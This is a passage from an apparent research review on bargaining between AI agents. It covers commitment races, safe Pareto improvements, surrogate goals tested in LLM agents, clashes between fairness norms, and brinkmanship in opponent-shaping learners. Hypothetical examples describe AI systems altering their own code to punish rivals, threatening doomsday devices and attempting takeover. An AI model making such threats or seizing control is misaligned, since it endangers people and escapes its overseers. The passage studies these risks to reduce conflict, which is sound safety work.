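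A two-by-two table can therefore reproduce this model, because each party only decides whether to attempt the maximum. But a researcher who assumed the table must be Chicken would expect somebody to give way and miss the case in which both parties always attempt it.

Firmer commitments do not always cause more conflict. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who can renew their commitments in every round of a negotiation. If they must agree unanimously, an efficient outcome is possible only when commitments are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. If a majority can decide, every equilibrium is efficient.

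### When a harsh demand stiffens the other side

Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that a party is equally likely to back down whether it would concede a little or a lot. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, makes the penalty for backing down grow with the amount conceded, so a party that asks for more makes it harder for its opponent to back down.

Suppose that each point of overlap between the demands costs a party that concedes one extra point, and that both get nothing if neither concedes. If both demand 60 out of 100, the overlap is 20. A party that concedes receives the remaining 40, loses 20 of it to the cost of backing down, and keeps 20. The same calculation for other demands gives:

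| Demands of players 1 and 2 | What conceding is worth to each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 20, 20 | Either may concede to the other |
| 75 and 60 | 5, −10 | Player 1 concedes |
| 80 and 80 | −40, −40 | Neither concedes |

In the second row, player 1 asks for so much that player 2 would rather get nothing than concede. Player 1 then has to back down and keeps only 5, when it could have had 40 by asking for 40 at the start.

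In the full model, the parties can make new demands after a round in which neither concedes. This model has many equilibria, some with delay. Dutta then considers parties who would renegotiate any plan that left both worse off, and finds that they agree immediately. As the penalties for conceding become very large, only one division remains possible, and it depends on the parties' patience and the relative size of their penalties. In a one-round version, a party with a higher penalty for conceding gets a better deal. In these cases, firmness affects who gets more but doesn't cause a breakdown.

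Each row of the table above is a two-by-two game, and only the first resembles Chicken, with one equilibrium favouring each player. A fixed Chicken table can represent the standoff at 60 and 60, but it can't show that player 1 would turn the standoff into a defeat by asking for 75. That prospect keeps demands moderate in Dutta's model.

Which model suits AI systems depends on what would make their commitments firm. A rule in an agent's code might hold regardless of what the other side demands, as commitments do in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. A company that would lose face by letting its agent retreat fits Dutta's model better, since a small retreat would embarrass it less than a large one.

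### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* applies the logic of the steering wheel to advanced AI. It concerns "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by expected results and don't care whether someone created their present options by bullying them. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats when it expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do.

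An agent commits "before" another if it commits without having taken the other's commitment into account, regardless of clock time, so two agents can each commit before the other. In the post's example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

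Kokotajlo argued that even intelligent systems that foresee this have a reason not to wait, because an agent that learns of another's commitment will adapt to it. They are therefore under pressure to commit while still ignorant, before they have thought of a better commitment. People seldom make devastating threats, but he argued that an AI system could bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do, and could more easily prove that it had done so. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem but thought the stakes justified much more work on them.

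A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives a simpler example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either discovers the other's. The problem is the same as in Schelling's bargaining by letter, except that the delay comes from verification instead of the post.

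Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if it proved incompatible with the other's. The agenda explains why a system might refuse. A rival that can see the system will back down from a clash has a reason to demand more. An unconditional commitment removes that reason but risks a clash.

### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist and one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, replied that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. Suppose an opponent demands $6 out of $10 and the responder considers $5 fair. Yudkowsky would have the responder accept with a probability just under 5/6. The demand then earns the opponent slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, so it gains nothing over asking for $5, however early it commits. By the same rule, the responder would accept a demand for $9 just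 under 5/9 of the time.

Under this policy, the responder neither always accepts an unfair demand nor always refuses it. When the other side demands $6, the two sides lose the money only about one time in six. The responder expects about $3.33, less than the $4 it would get by always accepting, but it takes this loss so that others will have no reason to demand $6.

The rejoinder is that the opponent may have committed while expecting a different policy. Committing need not be foolish. Suppose the opponent believes that a fraction *f* of responders always give in and that the rest follow Yudkowsky's rule. A demand for $6 then earns about 6*f* + 5(1 − *f*), or 5 + *f*, which is more than $5 whenever *f* is noticeably above zero. Responders who follow the rule could refuse more often to compensate, but if the opponent believes that more than five sixths of responders always give in, even certain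 refusal by the rest would not deter it. A responder who follows the rule can't undo the commitment once it is made, and still has to refuse some of the time.

The two sides may also disagree about what is fair. If the responder thinks the other side deserves only $4, it will reject a sincere demand for $5 at least one time in five. Each side can try to push the other towards its own standard this way, and the policy doesn't determine whose standard should prevail. But both sides lose less from the disagreement than they would in a game where two firm players always crash.

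### Keeping the demands and reducing the damage

Safe Pareto improvements address cases where the parties can't agree on what is fair. The Center on Long-Term Risk defines one as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. The usual method is to reduce the damage from conflict while committing to bargain as if the damage were unchanged.

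Clifton's Chicken table shows why the second part is necessary. If a crash gives each driver a payoff of −10, each holds firm a tenth of the time in the mixed equilibrium and has an expected payoff of −0.1. Padding the cars so that a crash gives each driver −2 would make each hold firm half the time, lowering the expected payoff to −0.5. But if both drivers still held firm only a tenth of the time, the padding would raise their expected payoff to −0.02.

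In the Center's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each system keeps its demand but adds a fallback to its strategy. If the talks fail and the other side has adopted the same fallback, both try to take over without using doomsday devices. They still fight, but less destructively. The systems could also fall back on a simulated war of the kind Clifton suggested.

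Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through an example based on Chicken. The players could agree to toss a coin for the better outcome, which would give each an average of 3. But if each expects to get its way by daring, each expects 5 and will refuse the coin. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead replace every payoff with half its old value plus 2.5:

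| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Because the same rule changes all the payoffs, the players' incentives stay the same. In the mixed equilibrium, each player still dares one time in six, so both dare at once one time in 36, but each player's expected payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8. A player who expects to win has no reason to object, since no outcome has become worse for anyone.

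The extra value in this example comes from player 2's third option, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose it alone, but the players can agree to use it and share the proceeds. Ordinary symmetric Chicken has no such extra value, because every outcome except the crash already produces the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by having the players sell a contract to an outsider. When both players would have crashed, they choose a peaceful outcome instead and pay the outsider the 24 they save. A buyer who expects to be paid one time in 36 should pay up to 2/3 for the contract, and the players keep that payment whatever happens.

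A surrogate goal is another way to limit the damage. For example, a rival might threaten a company's AI agent that it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the company. The company can make its agent care just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get its way, but carrying out that threat would not harm the company.

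Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested this idea in 101 scenarios. They wanted a language model to give in to threats of burning money exactly as often as it gave in to the ordinary threats. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better:

- Fine-tuning the model on its own responses to the ordinary threats.
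- Asking the model in separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one, and respond to the translation without seeing the original.

Fine-tuning matched the target behaviour slightly better, while the separate prompts had fewer side effects on other decisions. The experiment used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. It shows that a model can adopt the required behaviour, but it didn't test whether a rival would believe this and change its threats.

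### What safe Pareto improvements still assume

Everyone gains if all parties adopt the same safe Pareto improvement and don't change their demands. Whether each party would choose to adopt it is a separate question. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), where agents submit programs that can respond to each other. They find conditions under which each agent prefers a program with a fallback, and no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several assumptions behind this result that researchers still need to relax or understand better:

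- **Timing.** The agents commit independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the argument may survive without this assumption, but the Center has not settled the matter. One agent might otherwise announce its commitment early to influence the other.
- **Beliefs.** An agent does not expect others to bargain harder against it because it has adopted a fallback.
- **Verification.** Agents can check what the other's program would have done in different circumstances. Without this, an agent can't be sure that the other would have made the same demand if there had been no fallback.

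Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, and this can recreate the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found in randomly generated games that allowing payments generally made this disagreement harder to resolve, because players can use them to shift gains between themselves.

It is hard to define what it means for demands to stay unchanged. The Center gives the example of an agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart adopts the fallback, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't. The agent passes a test based only on its response to the counterpart's choice, even though the prospect of a less damaging conflict has raised its demand. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Chicken tables cannot show this effect, because the players choose only whether to dare, and the size of the demand is fixed.

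## Whether symmetry makes the problem too easy

Two AI systems that have not yet committed to anything can avoid a clash in Chicken or battle of the sexes by simply tossing a coin for the better deal. The coin looks fair because each game puts both players in the same position, which real disputes seldom do. Agents that succeed in these games may therefore have solved only an easy version of the problem. Stastny and colleagues made this complaint about battle of the sexes in 2021 and proposed keeping the payoff table small but making it asymmetric.

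### What a coin or a rota achieves

A two-player game is symmetric if, for every pair of payoffs the players can reach, they can also reach that pair with the roles swapped. In the earlier version of battle of the sexes, the two matches have payoffs (3, 2) and (2, 3). Suppose both players watch a fair coin and go to Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Each then expects ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5, about twice the 1.2 that each expects in the mixed equilibrium. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because a player who goes to the other concert ends up alone and gets 0. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player is assigned an action by a signal and no player gains by deviating from it.

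A welfare function scores outcomes by the payoffs of all parties, and it is impartial if swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Three common ones give these results:

- The total payoff is 5 for either concert and 5 for the coin.
- The payoff of the worse-off player is 2 for either concert and 2.5 for the coin.
- The product of the payoffs, which the Nash bargaining solution maximises, is 6 for either concert and 6.25 for the coin.

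Total payoff gives no reason to choose or reject a coin flip. As Stastny and colleagues argue, every impartial welfare function can recommend the coin flip, so two companies that train their negotiators separately could both arrive at it. In Clifton's Chicken table, flipping a coin to decide who swerves gives each driver the same average payoff as when both swerve, but only the coin flip is self-enforcing.

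The toss should also be public. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) points out that a person may prefer losing a public toss to seeing the other side simply receive the item, because the toss treated both sides alike. A secret toss with the same odds would not have this benefit.

If the game repeats, the players can take turns instead, and each again averages 2.5. They still have to settle whose favourite comes first, but this matters little. With the discount factor of 0.96 per round that Stastny and colleagues used, the player who gets their favourite first averages 2.51 and the other 2.49.

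### Making the small game unequal

Stastny and colleagues change the payoffs to these:

| Asymmetric battle of the sexes | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are still Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players still rank them in opposite orders. But the three welfare functions now disagree:

| | Bach | Stravinsky | Fair coin |
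|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoffs | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Total | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
| Worse-off player's payoff | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Product | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

Of all the lotteries, the fair coin gives the largest product of expected payoffs. If the players go to Bach with probability *p*, their expected payoffs are 2 + 2*p* and 2 − *p*, and the product, 4 + 2*p* − 2*p*², is largest at *p* = ½.

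Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers have trained their systems on incompatible standards like these. The systems would fail to coordinate even though each developer could defend its choice as impartial. Unequal payoffs don't always cause this problem. If the two matches had payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial standard would favour the second, which has a lower total and a much worse result for the worse-off player.

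However, the 4, 1 and 2, 2 table is less unequal than it looks. Doubling player 2's payoffs turns it into 4, 2 and 2, 4, which is a symmetric game. This doesn't change what either player wants to do, because it only measures player 2's payoffs in smaller units. Two systems that refused to compare payoffs between players would therefore treat the game as symmetric and toss a coin. They would disagree only if at least one of them made such comparisons, which are needed both to add up the players' payoffs and to identify the worse-off player.

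Lowering player 1's payoff at Stravinsky from 2 to 1 removes this hidden symmetry. Four standards then recommend four different lotteries:

| Standard | Chance of Bach | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 4, 1 |
| Largest product (Nash) | 83% | 3.5, 1.17 |
| Same fraction of each player's best payoff (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 60% | 2.8, 1.4 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | 25% | 1.75, 1.75 |

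More capable systems would not necessarily agree on a bargaining solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that the choice between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions depends on which axioms are accepted, not on which optimiser is used. The Nash solution does not change when an option nobody would have chosen is removed, but a player can end up worse off when the available outcomes improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the opposite strength and weakness.

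Even developers who choose the same formula can choose different disagreement payoffs. According to the same paper, designers usually leave these payoffs implicit. If player 1 in the 4, 1 and 2, 2 game got 1 instead of 0 from an evening alone, the players would go to Bach 75% of the time under the Nash solution, instead of 50%.

### Agents that trained apart

In their 2021 experiments, Stastny and colleagues compared games with one obvious form of cooperation to games with several. They used four environments:

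- **The repeated prisoner's dilemma.**
- **Coin Game.** A red and a blue player move around a grid and get 1 for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Cooperation means leaving the other's coins alone.
- **Repeated asymmetric battle of the sexes**, with the 4, 1 and 2, 2 payoffs.
- **An asymmetric bargaining version of Coin Game.** Some coins require both players to step on them together, which produces the largest total but benefits one player more. Only the player of the matching colour can take the others. A standard that cares about inequality lets the disadvantaged player take some of these without punishment.

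One learning method was LOLA, the opponent-shaping algorithm described earlier, which has no explicit standard of fairness. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and another to punish, and switches to punishment when the other player departs from the cooperative policy. The researchers gave some of these agents the total payoff as their welfare function and others the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

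They then tested the agents with their training partners (self-play) and with agents from separate training runs (cross-play). A pair scored 1 if it did as well as possible by at least one of the experiment's standards, and 0 if it completely failed to cooperate.

In Coin Game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, agents typically still cooperated in cross-play. In the two bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same welfare function and sharply when they followed different ones. Separate training alone therefore does not explain most of the drop in scores.

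The evidence is weaker for LOLA in the bargaining version of Coin Game. Nearly all the agents learned fairly equal outcomes, so the researchers had to sort them into two groups by small differences, and mixing the groups caused little extra failure. In battle of the sexes, they also discarded some tit-for-tat runs that learned the equal outcome when rewarded for the total payoff. The experiments show what happens when two norms clash, but not how often separately trained systems would end up with different norms.

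### Agents that can switch norms

Stastny and colleagues' solution was to give an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. If the other player seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent picks again from its set. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions in the set. In battle of the sexes, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

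These are the cross-play scores in the bargaining version of Coin Game:

| First agent accepts | Second agent: total only | Second agent: inequality-averse only | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pairing scored 0.12. Making the first agent flexible raised this to 0.91, and making only the second flexible raised it to 0.69. The opposite pairing scored 0.92, so the two rigid standards clashed in only one direction. This is probably because an agent willing to let its partner take extra coins doesn't object to a partner that never takes them.

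Flexibility has a cost, because a flexible agent ends up following whatever standard a rigid one insists on. In the 4, 1 and 2, 2 game, suppose each player either insists on its favourite match or accepts both, and that two flexible players are equally likely to settle on either. Ignoring the time they spend finding a match, they expect:

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
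| **Player 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This game is Chicken, so switching between norms moves the conflict from the choice of concert to the choice of how flexible an agent to deploy. That may still be an improvement, because a developer who expects a rigid opponent has a reason to make its own agent flexible.

Stastny and colleagues also show that better design can't remove this trade-off entirely. Suppose two norms are both equilibria and each player follows the one it prefers. Neither player can get more than it would under the norm it likes less, because otherwise it would gain by deviating from that norm, which would then not be an equilibrium. In the example, the limit is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, both less than a coin toss would give them. An agent that exceeds its limit against other norms isn't playing an equilibrium strategy,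 so an opponent can exploit it.

Later work has found this kind of conflict in larger settings. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy, includes a map on which two players border the same neutral province. Giving the province to either player is a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, and each player prefers the equilibrium in which it gets the province.

*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) uses an outside randomising device to prevent two agents from making mismatched moves. But the strategies the device selects can depend on which of four bargaining solutions it uses, so the agents still need to agree on one.

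*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) had language models negotiate over allocations after aligning some of them with particular ethical frameworks. The negotiations did not fully converge on a fair outcome, and an agent aligned with one framework did not consistently score best by that framework's measure. That is a problem for norm-switching agents, because they have to infer the other side's standard from its behaviour.

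### Symmetric games can still be hard to play

Symmetry makes the problem too easy only if agents flip a coin or take turns, and many do neither. Stastny and colleagues remark that unmodified LOLA would also fail to coordinate in the symmetric version of battle of the sexes. That game has a fair solution, but nothing in the training leads separately trained agents to it.

Symmetry can even make coordination harder. If two players both alternate and both start with the other's favourite, they fail to coordinate in the first round, then both switch to their own favourites and fail again, and so on forever. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., journal version 2025) includes this strategy, which never coordinated when paired with itself.

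Some language models do much the same. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten rounds of Snowdrift, another name for Chicken. If both players yielded, each got 3. If only one yielded, it got 1 and the other got 5. If neither yielded, both got 0. Taking turns therefore gave each player an average of 3 per round.

In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B, both agents switched moves every round. But 88% of these pairs switched in step, both yielding and then both holding firm, and got an average payoff of only 1.5. Granite 3.3 8B behaved similarly. When the agents could exchange a one-sentence, non-binding message before each round, switching in this game fell by 52 percentage points on average across the four models, and average payoffs rose.

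GPT-4's failure to alternate, described earlier, had a different cause. The model could recognise its partner's pattern. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the partner's moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round onward, and from the third when it was only an observer. Asking it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own raised the share of rounds in which the two players coordinated from 50% to 80%.

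That prompt also made GPT-4 easier to exploit. When a prompted copy played an unprompted one, they chose the same option in at least 90% of rounds, almost always the one the unprompted copy preferred. Two prompted copies chose the same option every time, but it was always the one player 1 preferred. The prompt produced coordination without turn-taking in these pairings, although each lasted only ten rounds. In a separate test with 195 people, participants scored higher and coordinated more often with the prompted model than with the unprompted one.

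People often take turns. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone on a game with the same 3, 2 and 2, 3 payoffs, in which players have to choose different options instead of matching. Players took turns much more often when they could watch each other move towards an option before committing, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

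Simple learning agents did worse in a related game, even though they could see each other's positions. In *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the same group had agents race for a single prize that nobody got if they all arrived together. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. With two agents, one ended up taking the prize every time. This is efficient but unfair, and measuring only the total payoff would miss the problem.

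Results for larger language models vary. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), which included repeated battle of the sexes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the last round, GPT-4o moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and reports coordination rates between 62% and 85%. These rates cover coordination games as a group, so they are only indirect evidence about battle of the sexes. When models from different companies played the Nash demand game, their demands averaged between 32% and 51% of the total, low enough that most pairs would fit within it.

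So symmetric games are not trivial for agents, but normative disagreement did not cause most of these failures. The agents lacked a shared signal, moved in sync, or did not act on a pattern they could predict. A short message helped Lorè and colleagues' models considerably, but it would help less if each agent used its message to argue that its own standard was the fair one.

### Focal points

Players who can't talk or see the same coin flip may still coordinate on a focal point, Schelling's term for a solution that stands out to everyone for reasons other than the payoffs. For example, two people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100.

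In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this too. They began with questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where people had to choose the same answer as a stranger. Models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured central options and missed cultural cues. Allowing GPT-oss-120B more reasoning did not help. The model often wrote a longer justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

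The Bargaining Table adds a conflict of interest, which those questions lacked. Two players sit at different places on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks, and each privately assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, its new owner gets its value; otherwise both lose 20% of that value. Each disk is therefore a battle of the sexes, and the natural focal point is to give it to the nearer player.

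Aharon and colleagues had two models play against recorded choices by university students. With no special instructions, the results were:

| Model | Model's average payoff | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

The larger model played much like a program that always gives a disk to the nearer player. The smaller model earned as much for itself but left its human partners far worse off. Telling the larger model to be greedy slightly reduced both sides' payoffs, to 27.3 and 31.5. More reasoning again made little difference.

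This is good evidence that a language model can settle a conflict of interest without talking when the situation offers a clear cue. Chicken and battle of the sexes offer no such cue in their payoffs, so they may make coordination look harder than it would be in a dispute with a natural dividing line. The Bargaining Table also has many disks, so each player can gain some and concede others, which isn't possible in a single round of either small game.

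Aharon and colleagues show that two players may have no focal point in common if each finds a different equilibrium salient. In the game with payoffs of 4, 1 and 2, 2, the largest total may stand out to one system and the equal payoffs to the other. They also found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, so an experiment that pairs a model with a copy of itself probably underestimates how often systems from different developers would clash.

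## Whether trained agents practise brinkmanship in Chicken

When two agents have no shared random signal or focal point to coordinate on, one may still get the better deal through brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster to frighten the other into yielding. Schelling's account of brinkmanship depends on a risk that the players can raise a little at a time, but the only risk in Chicken's payoff table is a full crash. AI researchers nevertheless often treat Chicken as a model of brinkmanship. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), for instance, introduces it as "a brinksmanship game".

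### A risk that nobody fully controls

Schelling sets out the idea in a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". A threat to cause a disaster that would hurt both sides is hard to believe, because the side that made it would rather back down than carry it out. Schelling's solution is to threaten a chance of disaster instead. The risk has four features:

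- Both sides share it, because the disaster would hurt both.
- It rises by steps, so each side has repeated chances to back down.
- Both sides can see it rising.
- Neither side fully controls it, so the disaster may happen even though nobody chooses it.

Thomas Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope, not the edge of a cliff. People on it can't be sure where they will slip, and the danger grows as they go further down.

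Clifton's Chicken table shows how much risk is worth running. Suppose the other driver is holding firm. Yielding now has a payoff of −1. Staying in the contest leads to a crash with probability *r* and otherwise to a win, so it pays on average:

(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × (−10) = 1 − 11*r*

This is at least −1 when *r* is at most 2/11, or about 18%. If the payoff from a crash were −20 instead of −10, the limit would fall to 2/21, or about 10%.

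Small steps make the threat easier to believe. A driver who holds firm for one more moment faces a crash risk of *r* if the other driver also holds firm. If the other driver gives way in that moment with probability *s*, driving on and then yielding beats yielding at once when *s* is more than 9*r*/(2 + 9*r*). That threshold is 4.3% when *r* is 1%, and 82% when the crash would be certain (*r* = 1).

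One-shot Chicken gives players no way to raise the risk gradually. A player can hold firm with a probability of 10%, but the other player chooses at the same moment and so cannot respond to that probability or back down as the danger grows.

### A test for learned play

Training restores some features of brinkmanship that the payoff table leaves out. A learning agent usually drives straight with some probability, which it changes slightly after each round while the other agent adapts. If the agents choose independently, the chance of a crash is the product of their two probabilities, so neither controls it alone. The risk can therefore rise in steps over a training run, even if each round is a single game of Chicken.

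An agent that ends up always driving straight has not necessarily used this risk as Schelling describes. Three checks help to tell the difference:

- **The other side's fear.** The agent should push harder if a crash becomes worse for its opponent and nothing else changes.
- **Visible resolve.** The opponent should be able to tell that the agent is becoming firmer, and the agent should act in a way that makes this clear.
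- **Adjustment.** The agent should raise the risk while its opponent seems likely to give way, and back off before the risk stops being worth running. In Clifton's table, making the crash twice as bad should roughly halve the risk it accepts.

An agent that fails the last check has merely settled into holding firm.

### Simple learners and small head starts

The simplest learners follow the gradient of their own expected payoff, which means they adjust their behaviour in whatever direction would raise that payoff if the opponent's behaviour stayed the same. In Clifton's table, the expected payoff from driving straight is 1 − 10*q* higher than from swerving, where *q* is the probability that the opponent drives straight. A simple learner therefore becomes more likely to drive straight if *q* is below 10% and less likely if it is above.

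Suppose one learner starts with a 50% chance of driving straight and the other with 49%. At first both chances fall, but the second learner's falls slightly faster because its opponent is slightly more likely to drive straight, so the gap widens. If both learn in very small steps, the second learner reaches 10% when the first is at about 19%. From then on, the first learner gains by driving straight more often, and the second drives straight less and less until it always swerves.

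*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) reports the same pattern in experiments with two simple learners. One learner always ended up driving straight while the other swerved, and small differences in their starting parameters determined which one swerved.

In the language-model experiments of Garcia Segura and colleagues, the letters used for the moves could determine which learner won. They gave one of two simple learners extra information about past rounds, and it won in 80% of runs. When they changed the letters for its opponent's moves from S and G to N and M, the better-informed learner lost every run. The new letters had changed how often the opponent swerved before training, and this difference outweighed the extra information.

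Simple learners fail the first check because they do not use the opponent's payoffs in their calculations. They retreat when the risk to themselves is too high, but they never raise the risk to make the opponent retreat.

### How opponent shaping works

In LOLA, the opponent-shaping method introduced earlier, agent A updates its parameters *θ*_A by this rule:

*θ*_A ← *θ*_A + *δ* ∇_A *V*_A(*θ*_A, *θ*_B + *η* ∇_B *V*_B(*θ*_A, *θ*_B))

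Here *V*_A and *V*_B are the two agents' expected payoffs, ∇_A and ∇_B are the gradients with respect to each agent's own parameters, and *δ* is the size of A's learning step. The look-ahead rate, *η*, is the size of the step that A expects B to take. Without the *η* term, A would be a simple learner.

That term makes A anticipate B's next step, so A chooses a policy that suits the one B will have after the step instead of B's current one. It also leads A to influence the step, by favouring changes that will make B learn something useful to A.

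Applying the rule to Clifton's table shows how this can go wrong. Suppose both agents use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.05, adjust their probabilities directly, and start with a 50% chance of driving straight. A positive number in this table pushes an agent towards driving straight:

| Part of the update | Push |
|---|---|
| Own payoff, if the opponent stays the same | −4 |
| Anticipating the opponent's next step | +2 |
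| Shaping that step | +3 |
| **Total** | **+1** |

Because each agent predicts that the other will reduce its chance of driving straight from 50% to 30%, both raise their own chance instead. The total is +1 whenever the two probabilities are equal, so the agents keep raising them until they are certain to crash.

LOLA passes the first check. If the opponent lost 20 in a crash instead of 10, the push towards driving straight would rise from 1 to 6.5. If the agent's own loss doubled instead, the push would fall only to 0.5.

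A later method, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), weakens the shaping part when it would reverse the direction set by the other two parts. In the example, those two parts add up to −2, so an SOS agent would retreat. This protection fails if the look-ahead rate is above 0.1, because the agent then expects its opponent to retreat so far that anticipation alone makes the agent firmer.

### Hutter's experiments

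Hutter trained LOLA and SOS agents on a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

The agents were transparent to each other, so each could predict what the other would do against it and respond to that prediction. To stop them from predicting each other forever, Hutter made each agent ignore its prediction at least 0.1% of the time. An agent could learn how often to use the prediction and how often to swerve in each case. The agents updated their parameters after every game, usually for 1,000 games, and Hutter repeated each experiment 100 times.

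An agent that looked further ahead than its opponent could win almost every time, as an SOS agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 did against one with a rate of 1. The agent with the higher rate learned to stop responding to its predictions and drive straight regardless, which Hutter compares to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Its opponent learned to swerve, and the winner's average payoff was close to 40, the highest possible.

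Results were less extreme when both agents had the same look-ahead rate and used the exact update rule. Two SOS agents behaved much like simple learners, with one swerving and the other driving straight. Two LOLA agents could do better, most often both swerving at some intermediate rates. In repeated Chicken, where agents could respond to past moves, Hutter found that two LOLA agents both swerved more often over a wide range of rates.

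When the agents used the first-order approximation from the original LOLA and SOS papers, however, both types crashed at high look-ahead rates. The approximation calculates the effect of a very small learning step and scales it up, which becomes inaccurate when agents look far ahead. Hutter attributes the crashes to each agent expecting its own defiance to make the other swerve. SOS was designed to avoid such "arrogant" behaviour, but it did not do so here because of the gap described above.

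Hutter also considered the companies or people who would deploy these agents, known as principals. Each principal chooses a learner, and its payoff is what that learner gets in the last game. The average payoffs for LOLA agents were:

| Own look-ahead rate | Opponent's rate: 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
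| **30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Against every opponent, a rate of 3 was either the best choice or statistically indistinguishable from the best, so principals have no reason to raise the rate further. But if both choose 3, they average about 21, hardly more than the 20 that simple learners get. The spread of results suggests that in most runs one principal got about 40 and the other almost nothing.

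The same choice worked well in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA agents with a rate of 3 averaged 29.8, close to the 30 that mutual cooperation was worth. Transparency and shaping helped the agents reach a deal that both wanted, but did little to settle which of two deals they would get.

A principal may also have reason to pick a more aggressive method. In the tandem game, each player gains by raising its own number, but both lose as the sum of the two numbers moves away from zero. Hutter found that two SOS agents did better in this game than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent could exploit an SOS agent. Choosing between the methods was therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both principals would pick LOLA and end up worse off than if both had picked SOS.

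### A threat that works in the ultimatum game

In Hutter's ultimatum game, opponent shaping produces a sensible threat. The proposer divides $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8 and offering $2. The responder always accepts a fair offer and learns how often to accept an unfair one.

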